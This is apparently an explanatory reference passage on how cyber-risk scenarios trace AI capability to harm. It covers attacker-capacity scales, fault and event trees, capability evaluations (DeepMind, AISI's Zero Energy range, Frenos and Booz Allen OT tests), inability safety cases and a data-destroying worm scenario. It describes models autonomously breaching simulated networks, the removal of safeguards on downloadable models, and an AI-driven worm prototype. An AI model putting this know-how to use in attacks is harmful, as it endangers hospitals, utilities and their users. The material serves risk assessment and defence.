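# Scenario analyses of AI-enabled cyber risk: how far they trace the path from capability to harm

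## What a cyber-risk scenario is and which links it needs

A cyber-risk scenario is a step-by-step account of how a source of danger could lead to real damage through an attack on computer systems. Engineers have long used similar accounts to study nuclear reactors and aircraft, and insurers write them to estimate what a large cyberattack could cost. AI developers, policy institutes and risk-modelling researchers write them to work out what follows when general-purpose AI systems can find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Researchers can test that ability fairly directly in a laboratory, but they cannot test in the same way who will use it, whom they will attack, how well the victim has prepared or how soon services will come back. A scenario has to connect the laboratory result to the damage, and published analyses differ a good deal in how much of that connection they support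 with evidence and how much they assume.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The vocabulary comes from safety engineering. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and harm is the damage that results, such as money lost, services interrupted or people injured. In writing about AI, the hazard is usually a capability of a system, or a tendency such as acting beyond its instructions. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use the ocean to explain the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is much smaller in a liner than in a rowing boat because the liner is a safeguard. An AI system that can write attack code is also a hazard, and the size of the risk depends on what could stop that code from disrupting a hospital or power station.

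Kaplan and Garrick define risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list. Each line of it holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole set of these triplets:

*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. In an invented example, one scenario has a 1-in-10 chance each year of a $1 million loss, and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $1 billion loss. Multiplication gives $100,000 for both, although a company could probably absorb the first loss and might not survive the second. Kaplan and Garrick therefore keep probability and consequence separate. They order the scenarios by damage and plot, for each amount, the probability of losing at least that much. Because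 the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, they call for a family of such curves.

A risk scenario here means an ordered chain of events leading from a hazard to a harm, including the points where defences may hold or fail. A risk model adds estimates of how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. A benchmark score only records how many test tasks an AI system solves, so it is neither. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats such scores as an input to a risk model, whose output has to be in units of harm and likelihood.

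Criminals attacked hospitals and banks long before AI systems could help them, so an analysis of AI also needs a point of comparison. The baseline is the level of risk without a given AI capability, and uplift is the change from the baseline that the capability causes. Analysts choose different baselines. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate it for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, assume that AI stops improving, so the attackers in their baseline keep whatever help existing systems already give. For the same future capability, the second baseline will tend to show less uplift because it already includes that help, so two uplift figures are comparable only if their baselines match.

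### From five elements to seven links

According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario includes the initiating hazard or threat, the preconditions in the surroundings, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where barriers may succeed or fail, and the final harm. The intermediate events include people's actions and the state of the technical systems.

That specification is general because it has to suit disinformation and loss of control over an AI system as well as cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, it is useful to divide what it covers into seven links. These are a working list for this reference, not a published standard.

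| Link | What it covers | Element of a well-formed scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the AI system can do that would help an attack | Initiating hazard |
| Access | How an attacker comes to use that capability, past any safeguards of the developer | Precondition, with barriers |
| Actors | Who would attack, how many they are, and their motives, skill and resources | Precondition |
| Execution | The stages of the attack itself | Intermediate events |
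| Defence | What the victim and others do to prevent, detect or contain it | Barriers |
| Direct damage | Losses to the organisation under attack | Final harm |
| Wider damage and recovery | Losses to everyone who depends on that organisation, and the time until service returns | Final harm, with barriers |

The preconditions are two separate links because either can be missing without the other. Criminals gain nothing from a capable system that nobody outside the laboratory can use, and even a system that anyone can download adds little if nobody wants to carry out the type of attack it helps with. The harm is also two links, because the victim's own financial loss may be a small part of the total. In a scenario where the AI system attacks without anyone's instruction, the system is the actor, and access means its permissions and network connections.

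### One attack on a hospital

To illustrate each link, suppose a new AI system can find weaknesses in the remote-login software that many hospitals use. This is the capability, and it does not harm anyone by itself.

A criminal group now needs access to the AI system. If the developer offers it only as an online service, the group has to get its requests past filters and account checks, or steal someone else's account. If the developer has published the model for download, the group can run it on its own machines and remove the safeguards. The group in this case is a dozen people who live off ransoms. They choose a hospital because it cannot stay offline for long and may pay quickly. Other groups with the same skills avoid hospitals because they fear police attention or think such attacks are wrong, so an analysis that counts every capable group as a likely attacker will overestimate the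 risk.

Execution starts when the group enters the network. It then spreads from machine to machine, copies patient records and encrypts the hospital's files. AI may help a great deal with entering the network and hardly at all with the later stages. The hospital's defences can stop the attack or limit the harm at several stages. The hospital may have repaired the login software in time, its monitoring may detect the intruders as they spread, and backups kept off the network may survive the encryption.

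If none of them holds, the direct damage is the loss of the records and scheduling systems, the wages of the people who rebuild them, and the ransom if the hospital pays. There is also wider damage, because ambulances drive to hospitals further away, which fill up, surgeons postpone operations, and some patients get sicker while they wait. How bad this becomes depends mostly on how long the systems are down. The same attack code could force a hospital to work on paper for two days, which is expensive for the hospital, or for six weeks, which is a public-health problem for the whole district.

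The same case shows why analysts look for a bottleneck, the step that currently stops most attackers. The new AI system raises the risk sharply if this group used to fail because it could not get into well-kept networks. It changes little if getting in was always easy and the group failed because hospitals restored their files from backups, even though its score on the capability test would be the same.

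### Describing the attackers and the attack

Analysts already have terms for describing the actors and execution links. The operational capacity scale, OC1 to OC5, sorts cyber operations by the people, time and money behind them. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set it out in a report for RAND, a US research institute, on how to keep attackers from stealing an AI model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Halstead and Righetti summarise the levels as follows and estimate roughly how many actors can reach each level but no higher. These estimates come from a small survey and are uncertain.

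| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical actor | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal group | 100–1,000 |
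| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | US, China, Russia | About 5 |

The levels describe operations, so a state that can run an OC5 operation can also run an OC2 one, and often has no reason to spend more. The steps between levels are uneven. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold at the other two steps. "AI lifts attackers by one level" is therefore a much larger claim about an individual professional (OC2) than about a hobbyist (OC1). If AI gives the few hundred OC3 groups an ability that only states had, the number of actors who could do the damage grows perhaps tenfold. If OC2 individuals gain the ability as well, the number becomes hundreds or even thousands of times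 as large. The scale measures resources and skill but not motive, so it doesn't show whether these actors would use the ability and covers only part of the actors link. It has spread well beyond its first purpose. Murray and colleagues recommend it for sorting attackers in risk models, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* matches levels of protection for AI companies' research secrets to the same five levels.

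The usual vocabulary for the execution link is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its two main layers are tactics and techniques. Tactics are the attacker's aims at a given moment, such as gaining a first foothold, obtaining higher privileges, moving to other machines or stealing data. Techniques are the ways attackers have achieved each aim. The catalogue gives defenders and researchers common names for both, and a scenario that goes through the tactics one by one is less likely to skip a stage of the attack.

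ATT&CK is only loosely a list of the steps in an attack, though analysts often treat it as one. Real attackers skip some tactics and return to others. More important for judging scenarios, the last tactic, Impact, covers only what happens to the victim's systems and data, such as their encryption or destruction. In the hospital case, it would include the encrypted files but not the postponed operations or the weeks of working on paper. An analysis can therefore cover every tactic in ATT&CK without addressing wider damage, recovery, or how many groups would want to attack a hospital.

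### Three ways to draw the chain

Safety engineers have standard diagrams for scenarios, and Touzet and colleagues review how each could serve for AI.

A fault tree works backward from the harm. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, say "the hospital has no patient records for a week", and asks what must happen to cause it. In this example, intruders must encrypt the records *and* the backups must fail. The intruders need a stolen password *or* a flaw in the login software. The analyst can then use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. The two in this tree are a stolen password with failed backups and a software flaw with failed backups. Since both include failed backups, better backups would protect against either route.

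An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier holds. In an invented example, intruders enter 100 hospital networks. Monitoring stops 60 of the attacks. Of the 40 hospitals still under attack, 30 recover using working backups and 10 suffer a long outage. If AI makes the intruders faster, monitoring might stop only 40 attacks. If the same share of the remaining hospitals recover using backups, 15 suffer a long outage instead of 10, even though intruders entered no more networks and the backups are no weaker. That share may fall, however, because intruders with more time inside a network may also find the backups. Touzet and colleagues stress dependencies of this kind and warn against adding up separate failure probabilities.

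A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees at a central event, here "intruders control the hospital's network". The left side shows the causes and the barriers that could prevent the event, and the right side shows the consequences and the barriers that could limit them. This layout makes it easy to see when an analysis covers one side much more than the other. Many studies of AI and cyberattacks would have a lot on the left and almost nothing on the right.

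A scenario can use any of these diagrams and still leave out links in the chain. Touzet and colleagues illustrate the event tree with an AI model that can write convincing phishing messages and that its developer releases without sufficient safeguards. The tree branches on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether defences detect the new method, and whether critical infrastructure is compromised. One outcome is a widespread failure of the power grid. The example is only a sketch in a table, but it never identifies the attackers, and it omits most of the steps a grid engineer would want to see between a successful deception and the power failure.

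### The criticism, and two kinds of completeness

Touzet and colleagues call the public examples of scenario building "helpful and laudable" but not yet comprehensive, because they tend to concentrate on a single domain of risk and "do not usually cover the whole logical chain" from hazard to harm. For cyber risk they cite Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who test how much AI reduces the resources needed for the demanding stages of an attack, and a study of computer worms by Halstead and Righetti, both of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The reference list dates the worm study to September 2025, but its current version is dated 2026 and discusses Claude Mythos, an AI model that appeared after the first version. The criticism therefore applies to an earlier version, and whether it fits the current one needs checking.

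The criticism is a general remark in an introduction, softened by "usually", and it does not specify which link is missing from which work. The critics also have a stake, since all but one work at SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation that builds its own cyber scenarios. For example, Murray and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the critical paper, developed their method on cyberattacks and put the full models in a companion paper. This doesn't justify dismissing the criticism, but SaferAI's scenarios should be held to the same standard.

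The two reasons correspond to two meanings of "complete". A chain is complete when no link is missing within one scenario, and a set is complete when no important scenario is missing from the list. An analysis can achieve one without the other. Halstead and Righetti deliberately follow one narrow scenario, worms that destroy data, and leave espionage and attacks that cause physical damage to other work, so their set is incomplete however well they trace the chain. A catalogue of fifty attack types with a line on each could be a complete set, but its chains would be missing links.

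Readers can check a single chain link by link, but a set of scenarios is harder to check because the possibilities multiply quickly. Murray and colleagues get 560 combinations just by crossing standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, and they model only some of them. Critics of a large American study of reactor safety raised the general problem, arguing that no finite list of scenarios can cover everything that could happen. Kaplan and Garrick concede this, but reply that it counts equally against every alternative to building reactors. They propose adding an "other" category for everything nobody has thought of, and estimating its probability as they would for any listed scenario. The main evidence for that estimate is that no such event has happened in all the years reactors have operated.

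That is useful for reactors, because many similar plants have run for many years, but much less useful for AI-enabled attacks. A quiet year with one generation of AI systems is weak evidence about the next, which may have new capabilities. Attackers also change their methods when defences improve. Including an "other" line in a cyber analysis is still better than not acknowledging what the list omits, but its number will be mostly judgement.

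## Capability tests built around the stages of an attack

Capability is the easiest of the seven links to measure, and most published research on AI and cyberattacks measures it. The usual test is the capture-the-flag challenge. A tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and an AI model passes if it finds the text. The score doesn't show which stage of a real attack would become easier, or whether that stage was hard to begin with. Some developers and institutes have therefore derived their tests from whole attacks.

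### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) set out a four-stage procedure in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They see a collapse in attackers' costs as the main danger from AI, because sophisticated attacks have needed months of expert work, which kept them out of reach of most criminals. They propose to track those costs by repeatedly pricing a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve, much as statisticians track inflation.

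To fill the basket, the researchers went through more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, together with records of past breaches. They gave priority to attacks that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven types:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overloads a service until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
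- SQL injection, which abuses a website's database queries
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about

The attacks on the list differ in scope. SQL injection is one technique for getting at data, while a ransomware attack extends to the victim's losses. Because the researchers chose attacks that AI seemed likely to help with, the cost of these attacks should fall faster than the cost of cyberattacks in general.

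In the second stage, the researchers looked for bottlenecks in the seven phases of the Cyberattack Chain, a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. They picked thirteen high-impact attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Ten offensive security experts at Google each took two attacks and estimated how many working days a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI tools. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

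| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the attack tools) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (theft, destruction or another final aim) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation (using a weakness) | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
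| Command and control (directing the machines taken over) | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The $525,000 comes almost entirely from one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without it the average is $16,500.

The survey measures what an attack costs, which isn't quite the same as what stops attackers. Most groups may fail at a phase that costs almost nothing, as the criminals in the hospital example could if the hospital had good backups. Every serious group may also manage a phase that is expensive. The threshold for calling a phase a bottleneck is also low, since an even split of costs over seven phases would put each one above it, at 14%. And because the thirteen attacks were all chosen for their impact, the survey leaves out the many attempts that defenders stopped early.

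For the third stage, the researchers took 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a testing company now called Irregular, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The challenges cover finding and exploiting flaws, evading detection, and attacking small simulated networks. In the fourth stage they ran an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. Its success rate was 40% in operational security (staying hidden), 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploitation. It often got command syntax wrong or repeated small variations of a failed approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at that point mainly helped attackers work faster and at greater scale, and did not give them breakthrough abilities.

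Those scores are now out of date. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on network attack simulation, 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, and 52% on evasion. The challenges differ, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, but the ranking has reversed. In 2025, exploitation was the weakest skill and evasion was among the strongest.

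The DeepMind procedure was supposed to produce a "cost differential score", which would measure how much a model reduces the cost of an attack. The published results give only solve rates and a heat map of possible savings, so we can't yet tell how much of the $206,700 for weaponisation an attacker would save with a model that solves 30% of malware tasks. The procedure also ends when the attacker reaches the objective. It uses severity to help select attacks, but doesn't estimate losses, recovery time or how many groups would use the cheaper method. The complaint by Touzet and colleagues about unfinished chains is fair in this case.

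### Simulated company networks

Separate puzzles do not test how well a model can join the stages of an attack. A model can pass every task separately and still fail an attack path that combines them, for example because it loses information it found three steps earlier. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* distinguishes tests of a single task, tests of a path with several steps, and tests of a campaign with several possible routes. It uses attack trees, which record what must already be true before each step can work.

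The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests of the longer kind on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of these tests, a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that each tenfold increase in the computing power available during an attempt added roughly the same amount of progress, and it observed no plateau.

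In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the company attack, called "The Last Ones". It finished 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version finished 6 of 10 in May. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the network in that test was small and weakly defended. The 32 steps therefore cover the execution link in detail but barely test the defence link.

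AISI tried to close that gap with its next major range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the network's protections, which include separate zones for office, management and research systems, a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection software on the computers. The designers did not plant a route through the network. The models started without login credentials and had one objective, to gain administrative control of the research zone.

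In December AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault cut another short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both amounts are within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation, the level of a lone hobbyist, but a hobbyist would still need a copy of the model without its safeguards.

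The range was better defended than its predecessor, but no human or AI security team watched the alarms or responded to them. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems had only the software updates available before September 2026. There were no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment found in real companies. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test therefore shows little about getting in from outside, since the models started from what AISI calls "assumed compromise".

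These gaps affect different links. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so the result has no bearing on access. The router error removes most of the first stage of execution, the absence of a security team leaves out much of defence, and the test ends before any damage. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that it could evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That judgement depends on how badly many companies protect themselves, which a cyber range can't measure.

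Haigh also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, to reach comparable abilities during 2027. He bases this on AISI's finding that they trail the most advanced models by four to six months. The safeguards that AISI switched off for its test are therefore likely to be a temporary barrier to access.

### Attack plans for water and power systems

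Attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, could do more damage than attacks on office networks. Two private companies published tests of such attacks in October 2026, but the tests measured different things.

Frenos, a security vendor, gave ten models a planning exercise. In a press release earlier in the year, Frenos (2026) advertised a free assessment to help infrastructure operators prepare for "Mythos-class" threats, as an introduction to the simulated attack testing it sells. The company therefore has a commercial interest in alarming results, which is a reason to look closely at what it measured.

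According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the study consisted of 16,980 tests: 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. The 90% figure therefore refers to the 2,520 planning attempts, about a seventh of the total. For each plan, Frenos told the model about the target, the access it already had, the available actions and the goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a sequence, and the researchers used a simulation to check whether that sequence would reach the goal.

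Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that three of six frontier models succeeded in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts, and the other three in 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) attributes the 17.9% to 31.9% range to the three most advanced models, which doesn't fit Key4biz's list of six. Frenos also distinguishes coverage, the share of attack routes on which a model succeeded at least once, from consistency, the share of attempts that worked. Coverage is enough for an attacker who can check a plan before using it, but an attacker who gets a single chance needs consistency.

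The published figures don't explain the wide gap between frontier models. The weaker three may be less capable, or they may have refused more often, and nobody outside Frenos can tell which because the company hasn't named the models. Yeni Şafak attributes the gap between commercial and open-weight models to differences in safeguards. But weaker safeguards should make a model more willing to write attack plans, and most open-weight models wrote fewer good ones.

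Frenos reports that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the model didn't have, and that the study doesn't show AI choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. These limits concern the hardest parts of an industrial attack. An attacker has to find a plant, get inside, and learn how its equipment is connected before planning the attack, and the models in this study started with all of that. The 90% success rate is good evidence that AI can help a well-informed attacker prepare.

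Booz Allen, an American consultancy, tested more of the attack chain. It built an isolated replica of a factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm, and told the models only the boundaries of the network. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight objectives. They mapped the network, found weaknesses, moved into the production systems and, in the last test, took control of the robotic arm and moved it. In one run, they got from the outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and monitoring tools slowed the models or flagged their activity, but the models often found another way. The rules required them to stop for human approval before anything physical happened.

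Together, the two tests cover planning and execution against industrial equipment fairly well, in laboratories that their sponsors designed. But moving a robotic arm on command in a laboratory does not show that an attacker could cut off a town's water. A real plant may have mechanical safety devices, manual controls and operators who notice that something is wrong, all of which affect what an attacker can achieve.

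### Why a capability score isn't a risk estimate

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda, then at the technology company Cisco, made a general case against treating such results as measures of danger. They start from the three standard steps of risk assessment, which are identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. Choosing a capability to test identifies the hazard. Measuring that capability helps estimate how often the hazard will occur, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but it leaves out the other influences on frequency and all of the consequences.

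They name four things that decide whether attackers adopt a tool: whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, requires little skill, or helps them get past existing defences. The consequences then depend on who adopts the tool and what they want, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models write fluent deceptive emails cheaply, so a capability test would suggest a large increase in phishing after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw reports climb until March 2023 and then drop sharply, which it attributes to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free web addresses. If losing free addresses hurt phishers more than AI writing helped them, writing the emails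 was probably never the bottleneck. Fluency may even be the wrong thing to test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

This evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. Counts of reported emails don't show how many victims paid or how much they lost, and one year is a short time for criminals to change their habits. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could explain the same figures. Capabilities have also grown a great deal since they wrote, and recorded incidents now provide better evidence on adoption than phishing statistics from 2023. The argument doesn't depend on this evidence, because we can't infer from a model's success on Zero Energy how many criminal groups will pay for such runs or which companies they will choose.

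The DeepMind method addresses part of the objection, because cost is one of the four adoption factors and the basket draws on recorded misuse. AISI's account of its result is also close to Lukošiūtė and Swanda's position. AISI notes that a real attacker would still have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, obtain initial access, and avoid or act faster than any security team. So the dispute is mostly about what readers may infer from a score. A score can still be a useful input to a risk estimate, and Murray and colleagues use benchmark results this way.

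### When failing a test rules a scenario out

Developers have often used capability tests for a different purpose, to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The formal version is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. Its main claim is that a model lacks the capabilities that would create unacceptable cyber risk. The developer lists ways the model could contribute to serious harm and identifies the capabilities each would require. The developer then designs proxy tasks, simpler exercises that the model should pass if it has those capabilities. If the model fails them under suitable test conditions, the developer concludes that it can't contribute to serious harm in those ways. This is an "inability"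 argument because it doesn't rely on safeguards or on anyone's good behaviour.

Touzet and colleagues object to using safety cases in place of scenarios. A safety case is meant to defend a conclusion about one system. It isn't meant to search widely for ways things could go wrong, and it doesn't estimate how likely or severe they would be. They want the risk model to come first and the safety case to draw on it.

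The template already works partly in this order, since its proxy tasks come from a list of risk models. But the argument depends on that list being complete. A developer who considered ransomware and espionage but not worms could overlook that risk in an otherwise sound case. The argument also fails once the model passes the tests. A developer whose model can take over a hardened network has to argue from safeguards, defences or limited damage, which requires analysing the later steps between capability and harm.

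When a model does fail, the inability argument works without estimates of motives, defences or losses. If a scenario depends on AI for a step that the attackers can't do otherwise, and the model can't do that step, then this model doesn't make the scenario possible. Suppose the criminals in the hospital example can't get into well-kept networks, and the AI system can't get them in either. Its help with writing ransom notes then makes no difference to hospitals with such networks. One well-chosen test can settle a question that would remain very uncertain in a full risk model.

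A model's failure at one step rules out an attack only if that step is necessary. The attack on the hospital requires getting into the network, but not through one particular flaw, so failing a test of that flaw proves much less. Zero Energy had no planned route, but the models found one. A person can also supply the missing step. For example, a model that can't enter a network by itself may be very useful to someone who has bought a stolen password. AISI didn't measure how much its models would help a human attacker, but it expects that human guidance could improve the results.

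The test must also have given the model a fair chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 30 commands per challenge, far fewer than a patient attacker would allow, and AISI's finding about computing power suggests that some failures occur only because the model had too little of it. Even a score of zero can be hard to interpret. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a Booz Allen comparison in which models scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine one in a large software library. According to the same report, however, Anthropic's models spotted the genuine flaw, and Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web interprets the zeros as a result of the scoring method.

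Testing a model with only a few attempts can also miss a capability it has. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a tester would more often than not record a complete failure. An attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Ten failures are therefore reassuring about an attack that allows only one try, but much less so when an attacker can easily try many times and the victim doesn't notice the failed attempts.

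Results of this kind also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. By December, the same model had solved AISI's hardened network in every run it completed. Irregular and AISI used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so both findings may be correct. But a developer who took Irregular's result as proof that the model couldn't break into a well-defended company would have seen contrary evidence about three months later.

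## A worked-out scenario of data-destroying worms

Halstead and Righetti start roughly where a capability test ends. They suppose that AI has given many more people one particular ability, and they estimate how much extra economic damage would follow in a year. Their scenario is the release of a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer without an attacker having to break into each one. They consider only worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt the data on the machines they infect.

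This scenario was chosen partly because of its history. Two worms of this kind, WannaCry and NotPetya, may have caused more economic damage than any other cyberattacks. Lone hackers also released worms regularly before 2005, which suggests that some would do it again if they could. One narrow obstacle seems to stop them now, whereas attacking a power grid takes a much wider range of skills.

### The exploit as the bottleneck

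An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to take control of a computer. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it requires no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and works on more than ten million systems. A worm with such an exploit can spread without anyone opening an email, and it can destroy backups and system files as well as documents.

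The main evidence that these exploits are the bottleneck is a leak. By 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built an elite exploit for Windows called EternalBlue, reportedly after nearly a year's work, and it used it in secret for at least five years. A group known as the Shadow Brokers then stole it along with other NSA tools. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released an update that fixed the flaw, but many users were slow to install it. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. North Korea's WannaCry began to spread on 12 May and Russia's NotPetya on 27 June. Halstead and Righetti describe this as two attacks within two months, although by these dates NotPetya came more than ten weeks after the leak.

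The two worms used EternalBlue differently. WannaCry searched the local network and random internet addresses for vulnerable machines and spread to each one it found. NotPetya entered through an accounting program used by most Ukrainian companies and spread only inside the networks it had reached. It also collected passwords from infected machines, which let it take over computers patched against EternalBlue.

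These two are the only worms since 2009 in Tom Johansmeyer's 2024 list of major attacks, which Halstead and Righetti use. The list has fifteen from 1999 to 2008, many of them written by lone hackers. By the time of the leak, email filters and regular patching had made worms much harder to write, but after it, two appeared within weeks of each other.

Prices also suggest that elite exploits are scarce. Brokers who sell to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for one, while a ransomware program like WannaCry's sells for about $1,000. If the tens of thousands of professional hackers working alone could write elite exploits, competition would soon bring those prices down. Halstead and Righetti also used an AI model to search Google's records of previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited. In this search, which they call preliminary, they found about four elite exploits from 2020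 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone, all from the US and its allies, commercial spyware companies or one prize-winning researcher.

The leak is ambiguous evidence. Anyone could download EternalBlue after 14 April, but only state hackers made a highly destructive worm from it, and even their WannaCry was full of mistakes. Either the remaining work was too hard for everyone else, or others couldn't finish it in the few months before most users had installed the patch. Halstead and Righetti estimate that this work took 3 to 25 person-months for WannaCry. They conclude that it may still be a real obstacle for less skilled attackers if AI helps only with the exploit, but add that an AI system able to write elite exploits would probably be good at the other programming too.

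It is also unclear what the leak changed. North Korea and Russia may have been unable to build such exploits. Or they may have already had some and saved them for espionage, since an exploit loses its value once a worm has revealed it. In that case, the leak made them more willing to release a worm, but no more capable. Halstead and Righetti don't choose between these explanations, and both imply that elite exploits are scarce. But their formula for AI's effect includes only a change in capability. If AI made exploits so easy to produce that states no longer needed to save them, states might also become more willing to release worms.

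A devastating worm may not require elite exploits, even if they are enough to make one. Reviewers of the report suggested that an attacker could combine several weaker exploits, infect people who visit a popular website, or release a worm that rewrites itself to get around defences. Researchers have since built something close to the third kind. According to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a University of Toronto team made an AI-driven prototype that spread across a test network without human help, and they say such a worm could target any known flaw. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* adds that the prototype ran in an isolated virtual environment and that, unlike older worms, it doesn't depend on a single weakness. An AI developer that tests only for elite exploits could therefore miss the risk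 from a worm that can use thousands of known flaws instead.

### The first-attack formula

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes by the highest operational capacity level, OC1 to OC5, that they can reach. For each class *i* they multiply two probabilities:

*pᵢ* = capability*ᵢ* × willingness*ᵢ*

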